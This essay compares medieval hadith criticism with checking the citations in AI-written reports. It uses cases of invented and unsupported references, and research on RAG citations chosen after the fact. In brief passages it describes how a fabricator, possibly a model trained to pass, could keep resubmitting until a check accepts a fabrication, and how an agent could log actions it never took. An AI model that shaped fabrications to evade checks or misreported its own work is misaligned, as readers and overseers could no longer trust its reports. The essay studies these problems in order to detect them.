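# Can Source-Chain Checks Catch Fabrication by Capable AI Systems?

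## What does it mean to check a claim by its chain of sources?

Checking a claim by its chain of sources means listing everyone who passed it on, from its origin to the person or system now stating it, and judging how reliable each of them was. Muslim scholars developed the most thorough system of this kind, mostly between the eighth and tenth centuries, to assess hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. Brown (2021), in *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, compares their method to that of a newspaper editor, who asks who a reporter's source is and whether anyone corroborates it. The method can now be applied to claims that AI systems write with citations attached, but this is difficult because the same systems can fabricate convincing sources.

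A figure about customer loyalty points shows what the check involves. In late 2025 the Canadian arm of Ernst & Young (EY) published *Points of Attack*, a report on fraud in loyalty programmes. It values the points that customers never redeem at $200 billion and lists a source for the number, a 2022 "Loyalty Economics Report" by the consultancy McKinsey. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, judged the EY report to be largely machine-written and found that the McKinsey report does not exist. Its investigators traced the citation as far as a blog post published six months before the EY report in Financial IT, a small British trade magazine. The post put the value of idle points at more than $200 billion a year and listed the same McKinsey report among its sources.

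Someone who follows the chain this far no longer has the reason EY gave for believing the figure, because the figure rests on a blog post whose own source is missing. The figure might still be right. The chain also continues forward, to sources that used the EY report. A Canberra Times article referred to the report, and more than 60 Australian newspapers carried the article. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all repeated material from the report in their answers. EY has since withdrawn the report, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

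The *chain of sources* (*isnad* in Arabic) is the ordered list of those who passed the claim on, here supposedly McKinsey, then the blog post, then EY, then a newspaper or a chatbot. The *text* (*matn*) is the content they passed on, here the $200 billion figure. A *transmitter* is any link in the chain, whether a person, a document, a program or an AI model. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026), which proposes applying hadith methods to AI systems, counts at least four transmitters behind a single answer from an AI-maintained knowledge base: the original source, the program that extracts its text, the model that compiles the text into an article, and the model that reads several articles and replies to the user. Any of the four can lose or alter something.

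*Corroboration* is agreement from another chain. It is independent only if the chains share no link or author that could have caused the agreement. A reader who found the loyalty figure first in Financial IT and then in the EY report would have two documents that both cite McKinsey, but no independent corroboration. Either EY's writers (or their software) took the citation from the Financial IT post, or one AI model supplied it to both, so the agreement has a single cause. The sixty newspapers also add no independent corroboration, because they all printed the same article.

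### Why Muslims began to ask for chains

Hadith are reports of what Muhammad said, did and tacitly approved. After his death in 632 they carried great authority in law and doctrine, which gave every party a motive to invent them. In the civil war between the caliph Ali and Muawiya, the governor of Syria, each side circulated invented sayings against the other. It was hard to misquote Muhammad unnoticed while the senior Companions, who had known him well, were still alive. Brown finds that false reports multiplied quickly after the last major Companion, Anas ibn Malik, died in 711. Ibn Sirin, a student of Anas, said that nobody used to ask about chains, but when the *fitna* (strife) came, people began to say "Name for us your men", so that they could accept reports from the orthodox and reject those of the heretics. Brown thinks he most probably meant the civil war of 680–692. The ninth-century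 compiler Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj records this remark in *Sahih Muslim Introduction 27* with its own chain, which runs from Ibn Sirin to Asim al-Ahwal, then to Ismail ibn Zakariyya, then to Muhammad ibn al-Sabbah, and then to Muslim.

### Chain and content, error and fabrication

A reader could also have caught the EY figure without checking any sources. The executive summary puts the value of all loyalty points worldwide at $200 billion and adds that 30–50% of them go unused. Later in the report, $200 billion is the value of the unused points alone. If at most half of all points go unused, the total would have to be at least $400 billion, so the two statements cannot both be true. Noticing this means checking the content, whereas checking the chain of sources requires no opinion about loyalty points. A chain check is therefore most useful to readers who cannot judge the content, which is the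 usual position of someone asking an AI system a question.

Checking the chain and checking the content can give different results, since a true statement may come through an unreliable chain and a reliable transmitter may pass on something false. Muslim scholars disagreed about which check should prevail. According to Brown, the ninth-century rationalist Abu Ali al-Jubbai accepted one hadith and rejected another with exactly the same chain, because the second contradicted the Qur'an and reason. His opponents among the hadith scholars wanted to rely on the chain rather than on fallible human reason, but they also looked at content. Al-Bukhari, the most revered of them, faulted a transmitter for a report in which Muhammad forbids the breaking of Muslim coins, since Muslims minted no coins in Muhammad's lifetime. Raja grades the chain and content of AI output separately, so that a good score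 on one cannot make up for a bad score on the other.

A false report can also come about honestly. The transmitter Sufyan ibn Uyayna used to recite a hadith listing four evils from which Muhammad sought refuge. He admitted that the original had three, "but I added one, and I do not know which one it is." This is an *error*, a falsehood that a transmitter introduces or passes on without meaning to. *Fabrication* is the knowing creation of a false claim or a false chain. Ghulam Khalil, a popular preacher in late ninth-century Baghdad, admitted to it when people questioned his hadiths about righteous conduct, saying that he and others had forged them to soften the hearts of the public.

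Outsiders often cannot tell deliberate fabrication from honest error. Critics alleged that *The AI Paradox*, a book by Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, contained references made up by an AI. Dignum denied it, citing "ordinary editing mistakes", and Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). With an AI model, it is also unclear whether it knows what it is doing in the sense that Ghulam Khalil did. A checker can mostly set that question aside, because the practical difference is whether the person or program behind a false chain shaped it to pass the check. A model could do this because it was instructed to or because its training rewarded it for passing, whether or not it has intentions.

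### Five ways a chain can mislead

The easiest fabrication to find is the *invented reference*, a citation to a work that does not exist, because a catalogue search will usually expose it. A ten-year education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador cites a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, that the National Film Board of Canada never made. Price (2025), in *Newfoundland's 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don't Exist*, relays the CBC's finding that the same citation appears in a university style guide, among fictitious examples meant as templates. The education department later attributed the false references to AI, in a statement that appears in The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. South Africa's government had to withdraw a draft national AI policy because of fictitious references, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws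 AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

An *unsupported citation* names a real work that does not contain the claim, so the checker has to read the work. The second instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines a KPMG report on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The report says the railway company JR East uses such agents to predict disruptions, but it cites a 2019 press release that never mentions AI. There is no sharp line between an unsupported citation and an invented reference. In 28 of the report's 45 citations, the investigators found a paraphrased title or a made-up detail attached to a real source, and for 12 more they could not determine whether a source existed.

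An *after-the-fact citation* points to a real work that supports the claim but played no part in producing it. For example, a model might answer from memory and then cite whichever of the pages it was given seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They distinguish a citation's correctness, which is whether the work supports the statement, from its faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on the work. Reading the cited page can show whether a citation is correct, but not whether it is faithful.

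To study the second, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, altered the source pages. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available. This is not quite a pure case, because the cartoon summary doesn't support the answer apart from the pasted words, but it does show a model choosing a citation by surface resemblance.

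A *manufactured source* is a real document that somebody created to support a claim. Suppose an AI agent publishes a web page containing a statistic and cites the page the next day. A checker can find the page and confirm that it contains the statistic, but now also has to find out who wrote it, when, and why. The EY report is similar but doesn't count as a manufactured source, because nobody has shown that EY wrote it to support a later claim. Still, a chatbot that cites it for the loyalty figure is citing a real document from a famous firm, and the figure does appear there.

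The hardest case is a *false record of the system's own actions*. Suppose an agent writes in its log that it read three papers and repeated a calculation, but it did neither. The agent is then both the transmitter being checked and the author of the whole chain, so reading more of the log will not help. The checker needs a record that another party made and that the agent could not change.

### What counts as catching a fabrication

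Two error rates describe how well a check works. The rate of *fabrications passed* is the share of fabricated claims that the check accepts. The rate of *genuine claims rejected* is the share of genuine claims that it rejects. A claim is genuine if its stated chain of sources is the real one, even if the claim itself is false. Both rates are needed because a check could pass no fabrications by rejecting every claim, or reject no genuine claims by accepting every claim.

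The second rate matters more than it may seem because genuine claims usually outnumber fabricated ones. If 40 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, a check that passes one fabrication in ten and rejects one genuine citation in twenty will stop 36 fabrications and miss 4. It will also reject 48 of the 960 genuine citations, so more than half of the citations it rejects are genuine. Hadith critics knew of this problem. Ibn Mahdi (d. 814) argued for keeping the reports of transmitters who made some mistakes but were mostly right, because if critics abandoned them, "all the people's hadiths would disappear."

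A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a checker balances catching false citations against wrongly flagging real ones. GPTZero estimates that its citation checker is more than 99% accurate (Fortune, 2026). If one citation in a hundred were false, a program that approved every citation would be 99% accurate too. GPTZero's Edward Tian told Fortune that looking up whether a paper exists is a different kind of problem from recognising machine-written prose, where critics often complain of false alarms. That seems right, since a paper's existence can be verified, but someone still has to decide what counts as a match. The company's tool treats a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination, so it flagged most of KPMG's citations, including several that GPTZero's human reviewer thought supported the claims beside them.

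The rate of fabrications passed is harder to measure, because nobody has noticed the fabrications that get through. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, was one of six scholars falsely cited in a journal article. She found out only because the editor wrote to her after retracting it. She suspects that most such citations are never discovered (Retraction Watch, *Above and beyond*, 2026).

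Even a careful measurement of how well a check works applies only to the kind of fabrication it was tested on. Careless people and programs make errors without regard to the test, so they leave signs it can find, such as a dead link or a press release that predates the technology it supposedly describes. A fabricator who knows the test can run it first and submit only what passes. Suppose again that a check passes one fabrication in ten, and that the fabricator can keep trying and see the results. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten attempts and 90% for twenty-two. If the check is only a catalogue search, the fabricator can pass it by taking a real title from the catalogue. This replaces the invented reference with an unsupported or after-the-fact one, so the checker has to move on to a slower and more laborious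 test.

Once hadith scholars refused to discuss a report that came without a chain of sources, people had a reason to forge chains as well as sayings, and Brown thinks forged chains were arguably more common. Critics responded by grading transmitters and comparing their reports with those of others. Raja adapts both methods for AI pipelines whose parts cooperate, where the problems are extraction errors, stale sources and details that a model makes up while compiling. The framework does address one kind of attack, a source with instructions planted in it for the model, and treats that source as a transmitter of bad character. It does not cover collusion among the agents.

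## How did hadith critics grade transmitters and chains?

Hadith critics graded a transmitter mainly by comparing his reports with those of other people who had studied under the same teachers. Ismail ibn Ulayya, a transmitter from Basra, once asked the critic Yahya ibn Ma'in (d. 848) about his own hadiths. Ibn Ma'in called them sound. Asked how he knew, Ibn Ma'in said that he and his colleagues had compared them with other people's. Little (2022) translates this exchange in *A Summary of Early Sunni Hadith Criticism* and summarizes the method. When A claims to have a report from B, the critic looks for a reliable C who has the same report from B. The critic does this for all of A's teachers and judges A reliable if other reliable transmitters usually corroborate his reports.

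Critics worked in this way from about the middle of the eighth century, the time of Shu'ba ibn al-Hajjaj in Basra and Malik ibn Anas in Medina, until about 1000. As Brown points out, a hadith first reached the critic as an unverified claim by the person who told it to him. The critic then confirmed the links one at a time, from that person back towards Muhammad.

### Who else reports it?

Ibn Hibban (d. 965), a critic from Khurasan, described a procedure for checking a single report, called *i'tibar* ("consideration"). In his example, Muhammad told a hadith to his Companion Abu Hurayra, who told Ibn Sirin, who told Ayyub, who told Hammad ibn Salama. A critic finds that none of Ayyub's other students knows the hadith. Ibn Hibban warns the critic to ask a series of questions before condemning Hammad.

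1. Did several of Hammad's students pass the report on, or only one? If several did, Hammad really transmitted it. If it comes only from one weak student, the critic attributes it to that student and leaves Hammad out of it.
2. Did any reliable transmitter other than Ayyub report it from Ibn Sirin? If so, the report has a source at least as old as Ibn Sirin.
3. If not, did any reliable transmitter other than Ibn Sirin report it from Abu Hurayra?
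4. If not, did anyone other than Abu Hurayra report it from Muhammad?
5. If the answer is still no, does the report contradict what others transmit from Ibn Sirin, Abu Hurayra or Muhammad?

If it does, Ibn Hibban considers the report a fabrication "without any doubt" and blames whoever alone transmitted it. In this example that is Hammad, because only his word connects the report to Ayyub. If an isolated report contradicts nothing, whether it is accepted depends on its transmitter's record.

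Little and Brown translate the end of the first step differently. In Brown's version, a weak student's report still helps to establish that Hammad said it, because it adds to another report from him. In the list I followed Little's version, which better fits the step's purpose of finding out whether the report goes back to Hammad at all.

Ibn Hibban is more certain about the culprit than his evidence justifies. Hammad could have made an honest mistake, or Ayyub could have invented the report and told only Hammad. A critic using this procedure finds the point where only one man transmits the report and holds him responsible. Even if someone else has the report from Abu Hurayra, that doesn't fully clear Hammad. The report would be older than Hammad, but he may still have heard it elsewhere and attached Ayyub's name to it, which was a common kind of forgery.

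Critics distinguished two kinds of support for a report. A *parallel* (*mutaba'a*) was another student's version of the same teacher's report, and it supported a particular chain. A *witness* (*shahid*) was a similar report from a different Companion, possibly in different words, and it supported only the idea that Muhammad said something of the kind.

The supporting transmitters also had to be reliable. Little disagrees with some modern accounts, which suggest that several independent chains were enough to make a hadith sound. He notes that critics rejected hadiths with many chains if every chain ran through a weak transmitter, and that they accepted some hadiths with a single chain of reliable transmitters.

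### From reports to transmitters

By repeating this check on everything a man transmitted, the critic built a record of his accuracy. But the critic first had to know who the man was. By the middle of the ninth century, critics graded a transmitter only if two well-known people had narrated from him. Otherwise they called him "unknown" and treated his report as unreliable.

Ibn Mahdi divided transmitters into three classes. Nobody disputes a man with a precise memory. Critics still accept a man who makes mistakes but is mostly right, although they may reject particular reports of his. If a man is mostly wrong, they reject all his hadiths, including any that happen to be right.

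Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj explained how to recognise the last class. The critic compares a man's reports with those of people known for good memories, and abandons him if most of his reports contradict theirs or hardly ever agree with them. Muslim's example is someone who claims to have hadiths from al-Zuhri, a celebrated scholar of Medina with many careful students. If none of those students recognises the man's reports, and he doesn't also transmit the ones they do know, nobody may accept his reports. Shu'ba also considered conduct, and rejected anyone who went on transmitting a report after everyone had agreed it was a mistake.

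By the early tenth century these judgements had a fairly standard vocabulary. Brown reproduces a scale of eight levels from the critic Ibn Abi Hatim (d. 938). Jurists could use the hadiths of a "reliable" transmitter as proof without hesitation, and those of a "sincere" one if the hadiths had support. At all five of the next levels, from "venerable" down to "weak", a transmitter's hadiths served only to corroborate others. The lowest level was for liars, whose reports critics did not use even as corroboration.

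The critics often disagreed. Malik thought Ibn Ishaq, the biographer of Muhammad, highly unreliable, while Shu'ba thought him impeccable. Later scholars usually let criticism override approval if the critic gave a reason, but they discounted Malik's opinion here because he had a personal feud with Ibn Ishaq. They made similar allowances for al-Juzajani, who detested Shiites. He was probably exaggerating when he called someone a heretical Shiite, but anyone he approved of certainly had no Shiite leanings.

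No critic graded Muhammad's Companions, the first transmitters in each chain. By 900, Sunnis held that all the Companions were upright, meaning that none had lied about him. Brown says the reason was practical as well as religious, because the earliest critics had met only the youngest Companions, if any, and had no real way to assess the rest.

Critics are also said to have tested transmitters' memories directly. One method was *talqin*, or prompting, in which the critic fed a transmitter material that was not his and waited to see whether he accepted it. In a well-known story, Ibn Ma'in reads a set of hadiths to the Kufan transmitter Abu Nu'aym and slips in some that Abu Nu'aym never transmitted. Abu Nu'aym notices and kicks him. In an even more famous story, al-Bukhari arrives in Baghdad and ten men recite a hundred hadiths to him with the chains and texts swapped. He says he recognises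 none of them, and then restores every text to its proper chain.

The Baghdad story is poorly attested by the critics' own standards. It goes back to Ibn Adi, a tenth-century critic born after al-Bukhari's death, who credited it to several teachers without naming them. The story about Abu Nu'aym is better attested, since its narrator says he was there. But both anecdotes praise famous men, and neither is good evidence that critics routinely ran such tests.

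### Gaps and hidden defects

Critics required everyone in a chain to have good grades and to have heard the report from the person before, because an unnamed go-between could be anybody. They checked how each transmitter described receiving the report. A transmitter who said "he narrated to me" was claiming to have heard it directly, while "from" (*'an*) left this open. The critic Muslim accepted "from" if the two people were contemporaries and had probably met. Others wanted proof that they had met at least once.

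A transmitter who used vague wording to hide his immediate source was practising *tadlis*, or obfuscation. The reason could be innocent, as when a student left a dictation session to relieve himself, got the missed hadiths from a classmate, and later cited only the teacher. But transmitters also did it to conceal a source whom critics distrusted. Shu'ba studied his own teacher Qatada closely and concluded that Qatada had heard only three hadiths from Abu al-Aliya, whom he cited.

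Critics could find some gaps only by comparing versions of a chain. Abu Dawud (d. 889), who compiled one of the main Sunni collections, described a hadith that Ibn Jurayj transmitted from al-Zuhri. In one version, Ibn Jurayj says "It was reported to me from al-Zuhri", which means that someone he doesn't name stood between them. Another transmitter, al-Bursani, gave the chain as "from Ibn Jurayj, from al-Zuhri", which looks complete on its own. Abu Dawud judged the version that showed the gap to be the original and chose it over al-Bursani's. The gap made the hadith defective, and he complained that an ignorant person would accuse him of rejecting a sound hadith in favour of a defective one.

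Critics called a flaw like this a hidden defect (*'illa*, plural *'ilal*). Another kind was "raising" a report, which meant attributing a Companion's words or practice to Muhammad. Ibn Ammar al-Shahid (d. 929–930) found an example in a hadith from the Companion Anas. In one version, Anas says that whenever the Prophet prayed hard for someone, he would ask God to grant them the prayers of a dutiful people. In the other, Anas says that "one of them" would pray this way for his brother. Both versions pass through Hammad ibn Salama, so the change must have happened after him. Ibn Ammar blamed Abd ibn Humayd, the last transmitter of the version that names the Prophet.

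Comparing two versions of a report can show that something changed, but not which version is original. Critics usually chose the version reported by more of the respected transmitters. If most of them attributed a saying to a Companion, critics treated a single chain attributing it to Muhammad as a mistake, even if that chain was strong. Al-Daraqutni (d. 995) applied this rule even to Muslim's *Sahih*, one of the two most revered collections. After gathering all the versions of a report about believers seeing God on the Day of Judgment, he concluded that the words came from Ibn Abi Layla, a scholar of the generation after the Companions.

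### Sound, good, weak and fabricated

A hadith was *sound* (*sahih*) if it came through an unbroken chain of reliable transmitters and did not conflict with better evidence. It was *weak* (*da'if*) if the chain had a gap or an unreliable link. *Good* (*hasan*) was a middle grade for reports that fell somewhat short of soundness but were fit to use. A *fabricated* report (*mawdu'*) was one that somebody had invented. Critics also used *munkar*, "unacceptable", for reports that lacked support they should have had.

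Critics could grade a hadith as sound without corroboration. The report that Muhammad entered Mecca wearing a mail helmet has only one chain, from Anas to al-Zuhri to Malik. Critics accepted it because others had confirmed so much of what al-Zuhri and Malik transmitted. They rejected another single-chain hadith, on teaching children good manners, because two of its transmitters were not consistently reliable. Critics also considered a transmitter's access to his source. When asked to fault the secretary of the Egyptian scholar Layth for reporting things that nobody else had from Layth, the critic Abu Hatim replied that the man had travelled with Layth and spent much time alone with him.

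This trust had limits. According to Muslim, if several leading scholars agree on what al-Zuhri said and another scholar contradicts them, the group is right, even if the dissenter is also a great scholar. But critics could accept a lone report that contradicted nobody because of its transmitter's record. A patient forger could exploit this by transmitting accurately for years and then adding a few inventions. The critics' main protection was to permanently exclude anyone they caught lying. Al-Shadhakuni (d. 848–849) had perhaps the best memory for hadith of his time, but critics rejected him because he was known to alter hadiths to suit the occasion.

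A conversation between al-Bukhari and his student al-Tirmidhi, translated by Christopher Melchert in a chapter of Sijpesteijn and Adang's *Islam at 250* (2020), shows how much judgement went into a grade. They discussed a hadith that says "the yield goes with the guaranty", meaning that a buyer who returns faulty property may keep what it earned him, because he would have borne the loss if it had perished. Al-Bukhari thought the report weak because one of its transmitters, Makhlad, had no other known hadith for comparison. Al-Tirmidhi offered three supporting versions. Al-Bukhari answered that the first came from a man with a bad reputation, that he had never heard of the second, and that the third had come up in a debate, where people are tempted to invent support.

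Al-Tirmidhi nevertheless graded the hadith "good and sound" in his own collection, and added that scholars followed it in practice. Melchert finds that al-Tirmidhi did something similar with more than a dozen reports that he admitted were uncorroborated or worse. In theory the grade depended on the chain, but established practice could make up for a poor chain.

### Judging the content

Early hadith critics judged the content of reports as well as their chains, as Brown (2008) shows in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism*. European scholars had long believed that the critics ignored content. Ignaz Goldziher, the Hungarian orientalist who founded the modern study of hadith, wrote in 1890 that they had no feeling for even the crudest anachronism if the chain was correct. But al-Bukhari rejected a prediction that the signs of the Last Day would come after the year 200 of the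 Islamic calendar, because that year had passed without any signs. Muslim rejected a report that made five chapters of the Qur'an each worth a quarter of the whole, which adds up to five quarters. The surviving part of one of his books on method contains nineteen such cases.

Brown argues that the critics did this far more often than they admitted. Their rationalist opponents wanted to judge hadith by reason, and openly criticizing content would have meant accepting that approach, so the critics expressed their objections as faults in the chain. His evidence is that many hadiths listed in early books under the names of weak transmitters reappear in later books of forgeries with explicit objections to their content. The overlap suggests he is right, but it doesn't prove what the early critics were thinking, since an invented hadith may well have both a bad chain and absurd content.

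If Brown is right, critics graded a transmitter partly on the content of his reports. Al-Bukhari sometimes called a report "not corroborated" when his real objection was that it contradicted something he knew about Muhammad. A reader who checks the chain and the content separately and finds fault with both may therefore be counting the same objection twice.

### Character or comparison?

Later manuals give more weight to the transmitter's character. From the thirteenth century, Sunnis widely required him to be a sane adult Muslim, free of sinful behaviour and defects of honour, much like a witness in court. Goldziher described the early critics as judging transmitters in the same way. In 1939 the German scholar Johann Fück added that Shu'ba had rejected people because he disliked the way they prayed. Little (2022), in *The Origins of Early Sunni Hadith Criticism, Part 2*, credits Eerik Dickinson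 with overturning this view in 2001. Dickinson found that the critics worked mainly by collecting every available version of a hadith and comparing them. Muhammad Mustafa al-Azami had said much the same in 1977, but with less evidence and less influence.

Melchert's counts support Dickinson. In a sample of 200 entries from al-Bukhari's great biographical dictionary, none gave a date of birth, 6% gave a date of death, and 6% evaluated the person's trustworthiness. This alone proves little, because the dictionary was mainly meant to identify names. The 717 comments on particular hadiths in a collection by al-Tirmidhi are stronger evidence. Melchert noticed only one in which al-Bukhari disqualified a report because of a birth date. In that comment, al-Bukhari said that a certain Alqama was born six months after the death of the father he cited. But in his dictionary, al-Bukhari wrote that Alqama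 did hear from his father, and that Alqama's brother was the one born after the father's death.

Melchert thinks that scholars often worked out biographical dates from the chains themselves, by seeing who had reported from whom. Using such a date to confirm that two people could have met would then be circular.

Brown gives character more weight than Little does, but he agrees that accuracy mattered much more. Critics accepted reports from Ibn Ulayya, whose hadiths Ibn Ma'in found sound, even though he once got so drunk that he had to go home slung over a donkey. Al-Bukhari used hadiths from an extreme member of the Kharijites, a sect that Sunnis abhorred. The jurist al-Shafi'i (d. 820) wanted transmitters with a reputation for piety and learning, but he too told his readers to compare what different students reported from the same man. The evidence suggests that critics ordinarily judged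 transmitters by comparing reports, and that character was decisive mainly when someone was a known liar.

Comparing a transmitter's reports with those of his teachers' other students tests him against evidence he did not make, provided that the other students have not copied from him. A forger can cultivate a reputation for piety, and the critic Yahya al-Qattan (d. 813) said he had seen more lying about the Prophet among people known for piety than among any others. A forger can also choose which names to put in his chain, but he has much less control over what the other students of the teachers he names remember or have in their notebooks.

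Critics knew that a transmitter who seemed to corroborate another's report might have taken it from him. Ata al-Khurasani transmitted reports from the Medinan scholar Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab that Sa'id's other students contradicted, and al-Bukhari distrusted him. Al-Tirmidhi objected that Qatada had transmitted one of these reports from Sa'id in the same words. "I think Qatada took it from Ata," al-Bukhari replied. He offered no proof, and al-Tirmidhi still regarded Ata as trustworthy.

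The method also depended on having many versions of the same report to compare. Al-Daraqutni could write his book on hidden defects, which fills eleven printed volumes, because he had a vast store of collections, notebooks and records of dictation sessions. Much of that material later disappeared. By the fifteenth century, as the Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti admitted, critics could no longer make these comparisons themselves and had to rely on what their predecessors had handed down.

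## How were chains forged, and did they grow backwards?

A forger could attach a new chain to an existing report or assemble a chain of respected names for a report he had made up. Hadith critics called these practices *stealing* hadiths and *rigging* chains, and they recorded many cases. Modern historians have argued that chains also changed on a much larger scale, as scholars of the eighth and ninth centuries took sayings that had begun with later Muslims and extended their chains back to Muhammad's Companions, and then to Muhammad. If this *backward growth* was common, an excellent chain may be a sign that someone improved it.

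### Forgeries that the critics caught

A scholar who had heard a hadith from someone disreputable, or with no chain at all, could not use it in debate. According to Brown, Amr ibn Ubayd (d. 761) faced this problem. He belonged to the Mu'tazila, a school of rationalist theologians whom the hadith scholars regarded as mortal enemies, and he wanted to argue that Muslims who commit grave sins are bound for hell. The hadith "He who carries weapons against us is not one of us" supported his argument, but he had picked it up somewhere and had no chain of his own for it. He therefore falsely claimed that his teacher al-Hasan al-Basri had transmitted it from the Prophet.

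The hadith scholars called Amr a liar even though they believed the saying was authentic. Checking the content could not have exposed him, because they found nothing wrong with it. In the terms used earlier for AI output, he was accused of attaching an unsupported citation to a true claim. The charge comes from his opponents and may be unfair, but it shows that critics could accept a report and still reject a particular chain for it.

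Abu Isma made up the texts as well. He transmitted hadiths about the virtues of reading particular chapters of the Qur'an, and said he had heard them from Ikrima, a disciple of the Companion Ibn Abbas. His contemporaries asked him why none of Ikrima's other students knew them. He admitted forging them, and said he had done it to bring people back to the Qur'an because they had become obsessed with Abu Hanifa's law and Ibn Ishaq's biography of Muhammad. Ikrima was famous and had other students whose hadiths could be compared with Abu Isma's, so the forgery would have been harder to catch if Abu Isma had named an obscure teacher, or if a few colleagues had also claimed to have heard the hadiths from Ikrima.

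A notebook of hadiths praising human reason did acquire support of this kind. The critic al-Daraqutni attributed the forgery to Maysara. Dawud ibn al-Muhabbir took the notebook and gave the hadiths new chains. Abd al-Aziz ibn Abi Raja' then stole them and supplied another set, and Sulayman ibn Isa did the same. A later reader could find four sets of chains leading to four different scholars. Brown presents this as a case of people multiplying chains to make a report look more reliable, but the same result could have come about without coordination if each of the three thieves merely wanted a chain of his own.

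From the tenth century, collectors prized short chains, which put fewer people between them and the Prophet, and forgers supplied those too. Al-Tabarani (d. 971), a famous but uncritical collector, had a hadith from Ja'far ibn Hamid, who had it from Umar ibn Aban, who had it from the Companion Anas (d. 711). Even if al-Tabarani lived to be a hundred, he was born 160 years after Anas died, and the chain has only two men between them. No other hadith scholar transmitted anything from Ja'far, and Brown suspects that he dealt in forged short chains.

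Concealing a source (*tadlis*) made a chain look stronger by removing a name. Only Shu'ba had a reputation for never doing it. Critics questioned transmitters to find out whom they had left out. Sufyan ibn Uyayna omitted only reliable people, so critics trusted him even when he hid a source. Ibn Ishaq often omitted weak transmitters, so critics relied on him only when he said he had heard a report directly.

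People also produced false chains without meaning to deceive. *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age*, Little's doctoral thesis on one well-known hadith, collects historians' explanations. A transmitter who had forgotten his source might guess it, or infer it from a family tree or the usual line of teachers in his city. Some scholars may have meant a chain as a statement about where a correct doctrine came from, rather than a record of who told whom. Historians still dispute how much each of these contributed.

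### Why the better chain may be the later one

Many hadiths survive in several versions whose chains stop at different points. In one version, a saying is credited to a *Follower*, a Muslim of the generation after the Companions. In another, with the same wording and sometimes the same names, the Follower heard it from a Companion. In a third, the Companion heard it from Muhammad. All three could be genuine, since a Follower might have repeated what a Companion taught him, and the Companion might have learned it from Muhammad. Or people may have extended the chain backwards one step at a time, crediting the Follower's saying first to a Companion and then to Muhammad.

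Joseph Schacht, a German historian of Islamic law, argued for the second explanation in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950). His reasoning, which Little restates and defends, begins with a change in what scholars cited. The earliest Islamic epistles quote the Qur'an and appeal vaguely to *sunna*, or established custom, but don't cite hadith. Legal works of the mid-eighth century mostly cite sayings of Followers. Around 800, jurists relied mostly on Companions. During the ninth century they came to rely overwhelmingly on Muhammad, after al-Shafi'i had made it a principle of legal theory that Muhammad's hadiths take priority.

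Scholars therefore had a lasting reason to attribute a saying to an earlier authority, and little reason to attribute it to a later one. A jurist whose only support was the opinion of a Follower from Kufa gained a great deal if the same view could be attributed to Muhammad.

The argument also uses the *criterion of dissimilarity*, a general principle of historical research which holds that people seldom invent evidence that falls short of their own standards. If a ninth-century collector who prizes hadiths from Muhammad preserves a version that stops at a Companion, he probably did not make it up, because he would have attributed an invented version to Muhammad. The version that stops at the Companion is therefore likely to be older than the collector, whereas he or his contemporaries could have created the one that goes back to Muhammad.

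If two versions of a report have different chains, the version with the less impressive chain is probably earlier. Schacht's rule was "the more perfect the isnād, the later the tradition." He also applied it to gaps. A chain is *mursal* if someone who never met Muhammad quotes him without naming a source. Since critics came to reject such chains, people were more likely to fill a gap than to create one, so Schacht considered the version with the gap older.

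Al-Hasan al-Basri often quoted Muhammad without naming a source. Ibn Sirin thought these reports worthless because al-Hasan was uncritical about whom he listened to. Yahya al-Qattan (d. 813) later studied them all and found versions with complete chains for all but two. A critic may take this as a sign that al-Hasan had good sources after all, while a historian who accepts Schacht's rule may suspect that other people completed his chains for him.

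Schacht's rule applies only to versions of the same report, and only when nothing else favours either version, so a flawless chain alone does not show that a hadith is late. The rule also describes only a tendency. The historian Gerald Hawting has argued that, in one early controversy about the rights of divorced women, a hadith from Muhammad is older than the Companion's hadith that contradicts it. The version with an incomplete chain may sometimes be the later one. As Brown points out, scholars such as al-Zuhri and Malik might quote Muhammad in an informal discussion of law without giving a chain, and a student might then write the remark down.

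The rule puts versions in order but doesn't date them. Little estimates dates from when each kind of chain went out of demand. He reasons that hadiths attributed to Followers mostly predate about 800, and those attributed to Companions about 820, because nobody would have bothered to forge them later. Hadiths attributed to Muhammad stayed in demand, so without other evidence, one could be as late as the book in which it first appears.

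### What the early jurists did not cite

Schacht also looked for hadiths in debates where they would have been useful. If jurists argued about a question and none of them mentioned a hadith that would have helped to settle it, he inferred that the hadith did not yet exist.

One of Schacht's examples comes from Kufa. Abu Hanifa's teacher Hammad told him that Ibrahim al-Nakha'i, an earlier authority in the city, had reported that Ibn Mas'ud, a Companion of Muhammad, did not follow a certain practice. But Hammad also transmitted a report that Muhammad did follow it. If that report was already circulating in Kufa in Ibrahim's day, Ibrahim either didn't know of it or defied it. Schacht thought it more likely that someone created the report after Ibrahim's time to oppose the older Kufan doctrine.

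Early jurists also argued from silence. Abu Hanifa's student al-Shaybani said his rivals in Medina had no hadith to support their doctrine, "or they would have produced it."

Harald Motzki, a German historian who spent much of his career answering Schacht, objected that most of the early literature has disappeared, that many of the surviving books are selections, and that a book from Medina tells us little about which hadiths people knew in Kufa. Patricia Crone, who generally sided with Schacht, had already made the point about Medina and Kufa. She also warned that a writer in a dispute often ignores evidence he dislikes. Ahmed El Shamsy explains the silence differently. He argues that the hadiths existed, but jurists did not treat them as a primary source of law until al-Shafi'i's theory spread.

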